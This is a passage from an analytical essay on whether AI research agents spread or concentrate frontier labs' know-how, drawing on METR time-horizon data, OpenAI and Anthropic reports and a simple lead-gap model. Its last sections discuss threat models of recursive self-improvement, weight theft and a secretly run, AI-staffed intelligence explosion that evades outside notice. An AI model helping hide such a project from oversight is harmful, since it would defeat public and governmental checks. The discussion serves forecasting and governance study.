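AI that does engineering bears on all four views. Brundage named automated engineers as the one thing that might let a leader pull far ahead. Liang called his team's growth DeepSeek's real moat, but that would protect little if a rival could rent a team of AI engineers. A lab could keep a simple recipe secret more easily if using AI engineers meant that fewer people had to know it. People who think compute decides who leads can argue that engineering also depends on compute, because agents run on chips.

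### Know-how by the hour

Much of the know-how in the earlier cases came from slow searching. Meta's engineers spent between several hours and several days on each hunt for a server that produced corrupted numbers, and an agent could read the same logs without a break. DeepSeek and MiniMax ran ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of a model to see what it contributes. An agent can set up these runs and compare the results. V3's communication code suited one kind of chip, so a rival with different chips had to rewrite it, and agents can do much of that rewriting. The rival would still have to pay for the chips for its experiments, but it might not need an engineer who has done the job before.

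Agents probably also help with the recipient's lack of background, which Szulanski found to be the largest obstacle. A newcomer who does not recognise the fault described in a DeepSeek report can ask a model presumably trained on the report, the replies to it and PyTorch's source code.

Two software rewrites in 2026 give an idea of how much time and money such work takes with AI. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language. The engineer moved about 535,000 lines in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) by Engineer's Codex reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work and estimated that it would once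 have taken a whole team a year or two. The AI bill was about $120,000, or 15 cents a line.

Both projects started from a program that already worked, so the engineers could check what the new version ought to do. A lab that has downloaded or stolen a rival's code can do the same, unlike one that has only read a paper. The rewrites therefore help an honest follower less than they weaken one of RAND's reassurances, that a thief without engineers gets little direct use from stolen insights.

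### How long a job an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its staff first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. Then, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they fit a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures. Such a curve can take the form

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

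where *p* is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes an expert *t* hours, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *k* were 1, an agent with a horizon of 27 hours would complete 80% of the tasks that take an expert about 7 hours, and 90% of those that take 3.

The horizon of the best agents was about an hour in March 2025. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March 2026 she thought this was much too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the estimate had risen from about 5 hours to about 12 between two Claude models released two and a half months apart. METR was running out of hard tasks by then, so the margin of error on the second figure ran from 5 hours to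 66.

In November, METR reported results on a new set of harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested.

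The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the independent analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculates the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time never changes by more than 10%. But if the human times were all off in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, and the 27-hour horizon could be 12 or 62 hours.

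### What agents do inside the labs

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher, not just an intern, by March 2028.

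Success rates for OpenAI's agents came out in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, the agents finish 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours. They handle 79% of the checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running finished models.

Recognizing from a loss curve that a training run is in trouble is a standard example of tacit knowledge, yet monitoring runs is among the things these agents do best. One likely reason is that a large lab has records of many past runs and their outcomes, and a model can learn from these without anyone stating a rule. Outsiders do not have the records, so only the lab can train an agent on them.

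OpenAI's figures also imply a much shorter horizon than METR's. If agents complete slightly under half of tasks lasting two to four hours, their horizon on OpenAI's own work is about three hours, compared with 27 hours on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the two at a success rate of 80%. Horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's tasks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's, and Naam says the gap is growing. These ratios are rough because the tasks differ. But the internal figures are the better guide to whether AI can copy a lab's know-how, since that means doing the lab's own kind of work.

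OpenAI's researchers still use many agents. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, according to Fortune (2026). The Rundown AI puts the heaviest tenth above $7,000, and notes that these figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers, not its own costs. At those prices, a rival with 100 engineers could match the median researcher's use for about $15 million a year, or the heaviest tenth's for about $175 million. A well-funded follower could afford either, if someone will sell it agents as good as the leader's.

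The most direct evidence on whether all this speeds up a lab comes from Anthropic, which let METR's staff examine its internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that its models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. When they included models from all developers, the speed-up in benchmark scores fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times.

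METR published its conclusions but little of the evidence behind them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Rivals therefore know that automated research works, much as they knew from OpenAI's graphs in 2024 that reasoning models worked. They don't know how Anthropic organises it, and Anthropic evidently thinks that is worth hiding.

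### What an agent doesn't know it lacks

The low scores on internal work may come partly from knowledge that no agent can look up. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent programming tasks in specialised codebases, each with its own conventions, and it solved 19.1%. When they gave it the source code of every component a correct solution would use, its success rate rose only to about 23%. Asking the agent to explore the code and summarise what it had learned brought the rate to about 24%.

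For example, the agent had to write a function that sets up document search. Another part of the program puts every query into a fixed template before turning it into numbers, so the function had to put the documents into the same template for the two to match properly. It also had to register its language model in a shared directory that other components use. Neither rule is written anywhere in the codebase, and the agent followed neither. Its code ran without an error but failed every test, and its written reasoning contains no sign that it suspected anything was missing. The stale product in Kimi K3's sampling software was the same type of fault, since its only symptom was worse answers.

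The agent in this test ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, which DeepSeek had already replaced with V4, and a stronger model might guess more of the rules. Jiang and colleagues also found a way to teach the agent these rules. They remove a working function, have the agent write it again, and run both versions on the same inputs. Wherever the outputs differ, the agent has broken a convention, which it then writes down. The software attaches this note to the relevant code and shows it whenever an agent works there. With these notes, the agent's success rate was 16.7% higher, in relative terms, than with the best competing method.

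This makes tacit knowledge look easier to extract than the first results suggest, but only for someone who has the code. A lab can use the method to record what its engineers never wrote down, and so can a thief with a copy of the code. A rival with neither the code nor the people has nothing to practise on. Making such notes also puts a lab's unwritten conventions into a file, and stealing that file would be easier than hiring the team.

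Agents are also weaker at judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning has mainly improved skills that a program can check, such as coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Some of the most valuable know-how is similarly hard to check. Microsoft's engineers, for example, needed two very large training runs to learn that their small trials had favoured the worse data mixture.

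Harry Collins, who studied the laser builders, thinks there is another reason why AI cannot make some expert judgements. *Large language models and scientific discourse*, by Collins and Thorne, starts from a 2014 study in which physicists explained why they had ignored a fringe paper on gravitational waves, a decision that rested largely on tacit knowledge. According to the summary in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026), Collins and Thorne argue that experts form such judgements by talking to one another in small, closed groups, which language models cannot currently join. On this account, much of the models' apparent progress comes from people writing down their discussions, so the intelligence remains with the people.

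The argument fits frontier labs well because they are full of small, closed groups of experts. A rival could rent an agent to help debug its cluster, but could not learn from it which line of research the leading lab's best people have quietly given up on.

The argument still leaves agents plenty to copy, however. According to Chuma and colleagues, Collins accepts that people can make relational knowledge explicit, and rules this out for the foreseeable future only for collective knowledge. Knowing the best shape for a block of 8-bit numbers, or the history of a faulty server, is relational knowledge. In *What Do Large Language Models Know*, the philosopher Céline Budding (2025) goes further and argues that language models can themselves acquire one kind of tacit knowledge. Chuma and colleagues describe this kind as structure inside the model that has causal effects although nobody has stated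 it.

Models also appear able to do more than repeat what people have written. In July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, in three dimensions. No mathematician had written down that counterexample. But a short calculation can check it, and there is no such test for a research direction or a data mixture.

Much of what a lab's staff tell one another passes through chat channels and shared documents, and the lab can also give its own agents access to all of them. A rival that rents the same model will not get that access.

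### Who gets the better agents

Whether agents spread know-how or concentrate it depends mainly on how the follower's agents compare with the leader's. Suppose that a follower is four months behind, and that agents then multiply the leader's pace by *L* and the follower's by *F*. After a year, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level is

$$D=\frac{4+12(L-F)}{F}\ \text{months}$$

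| Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Months behind after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 28 |

If both labs have equally good agents, the lead shrinks from four months to two, because the follower does the same work twice as fast. If only the leader has them, the lead grows to 16 months. The formula leaves out what a follower learns from the leader's products and papers, so it overstates the larger delays while the leader keeps publishing and selling.

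In the first row of the table, know-how becomes cheap for everyone. A follower can pay for debugging, porting and ablations, so experience matters less. But the follower might still depend on its AI supplier. Chuma and colleagues mention an experiment in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned it without help. Similarly, a lab that always rents its engineering may never build up the know-how itself, and would lose much of its ability if the supplier stopped selling.

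What the other rows describe could happen even if every lab had access to the same agents. Epoch AI says that a lab with more compute can run more copies of the best models on its own research, so the gap in capability could widen while the ratio of chips stays the same. In April 2026 it thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute on their agents as members of the public do. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI.) Wildeford adds that the companies have unreleased models stronger than the public ones, and that the recent acceleration appears only when these are counted.

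Some forecasters expect the agents to take over the rest of the work soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's estimates that AI already makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If nobody deliberately slows down, they expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. OpenAI's target is later and more modest. If Lifland and colleagues are right, most of a lab's know-how would by then be in its models, code and records.

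Know-how in that form can be copied exactly, unlike an experienced engineer's, because it is stored in a model's parameters. A model with V4's 1.6 trillion parameters, stored in eight bits each, fills 1.6 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in under four hours. The leader can run thousands of copies of the model as engineers at once, and so can a thief who gets the file and has enough chips.

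### Secret projects staffed by AI

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay apparently from 2025, takes the argument for concentration furthest. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in every field. The essay argues that a company might be able to hide one because most of the workers would be AI systems, whereas many people assume that hundreds of employees would know.

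The writer imagines a researcher on a secret weapons project in North Korea who may not leave the site, takes regular lie-detector tests and suspects that the news from other teams is invented. Such measures are expensive and make people less productive, but they are cheap to apply to AI workers. A company can record everything an agent reads and writes, erase its memory and keep it from leaving. A very small team of scientists could direct thousands of agents. The company could move its junior researchers to other teams to avoid a wave of departures that would attract attention, and use AI systems to watch the remaining staff for leaks.

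The RAND researchers consider an insight easier to protect when fewer people need it. In the earlier illustration of leaks, a secret known to 10 people usually lasted a year, while one known to 300 almost never did. If only a few people were involved, secrecy would protect both know-how and short recipes, because the people who used to carry know-how to rivals would no longer have it.

The writer considers several objections to the idea that a company could keep an intelligence explosion secret. The company might need customers to improve its models, and foreign intelligence services would probably find out. Satellites can see large data centres, but those that serve customers look the same as those that run internal agents, and most of the building would come before the explosion. The company would also have to raise money. The writer's middle guess for the cost is $10 billion to $100 billion,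 and OpenAI had recently raised $40 billion. A company could also keep selling weaker models. An employee who raised the alarm might not be believed, because the public has heard so many exaggerated claims about AI. One commenter replied that competition makes such a sudden leap unlikely and that the record so far is against secrecy. Another thought that model outputs or internal papers would convince people, and the writer grew somewhat more optimistic about whistleblowers. The writer calls a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible".

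By late 2026 the labs were only partly secretive. OpenAI published its agents' success rates, and Anthropic let METR report that its pace of progress had roughly doubled, so the acceleration is public. Anthropic withheld know-how, whereas a fully secret project would hide the acceleration too.

### Signs to look for

Outsiders should be able to tell whether know-how is spreading or concentrating partly from how long labs use a new model internally before selling it. If the delay stays at a few weeks, followers can rent models nearly as good as those the leaders use. If it grows to many months, or if labs refuse to sell their best agents to developers of competing models, know-how is concentrating.

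Another is the pace of labs that rent their agents. A study could compare the progress of several labs that do not make frontier agents before and after they adopted rented ones. If their speed-up matched Anthropic's, renting agents would be nearly as good as building them. METR's comparison does not settle this, because its figure of 1.4 covers developers of every kind, and METR's staff think the difference might come from how well Anthropic's scores reflect its models' real ability.

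The clearest test would extend the trial proposed earlier, in which a team without experience at that scale runs the R1-Zero recipe on V3-Base. Three such teams would get the same chips and spending limit. One would work alone, one with agents that anyone can rent, and one with the best agents inside a frontier lab. If the second team did as well as the third, anyone could buy the know-how of early 2025. If only the third team succeeded quickly, the lab's agents would have know-how that the lab had not sold. None of the agents could have seen DeepSeek's private records, and the trial would have to be repeated with a newer, unpublished method, because every agent has probably been trained on text about R1 by now.
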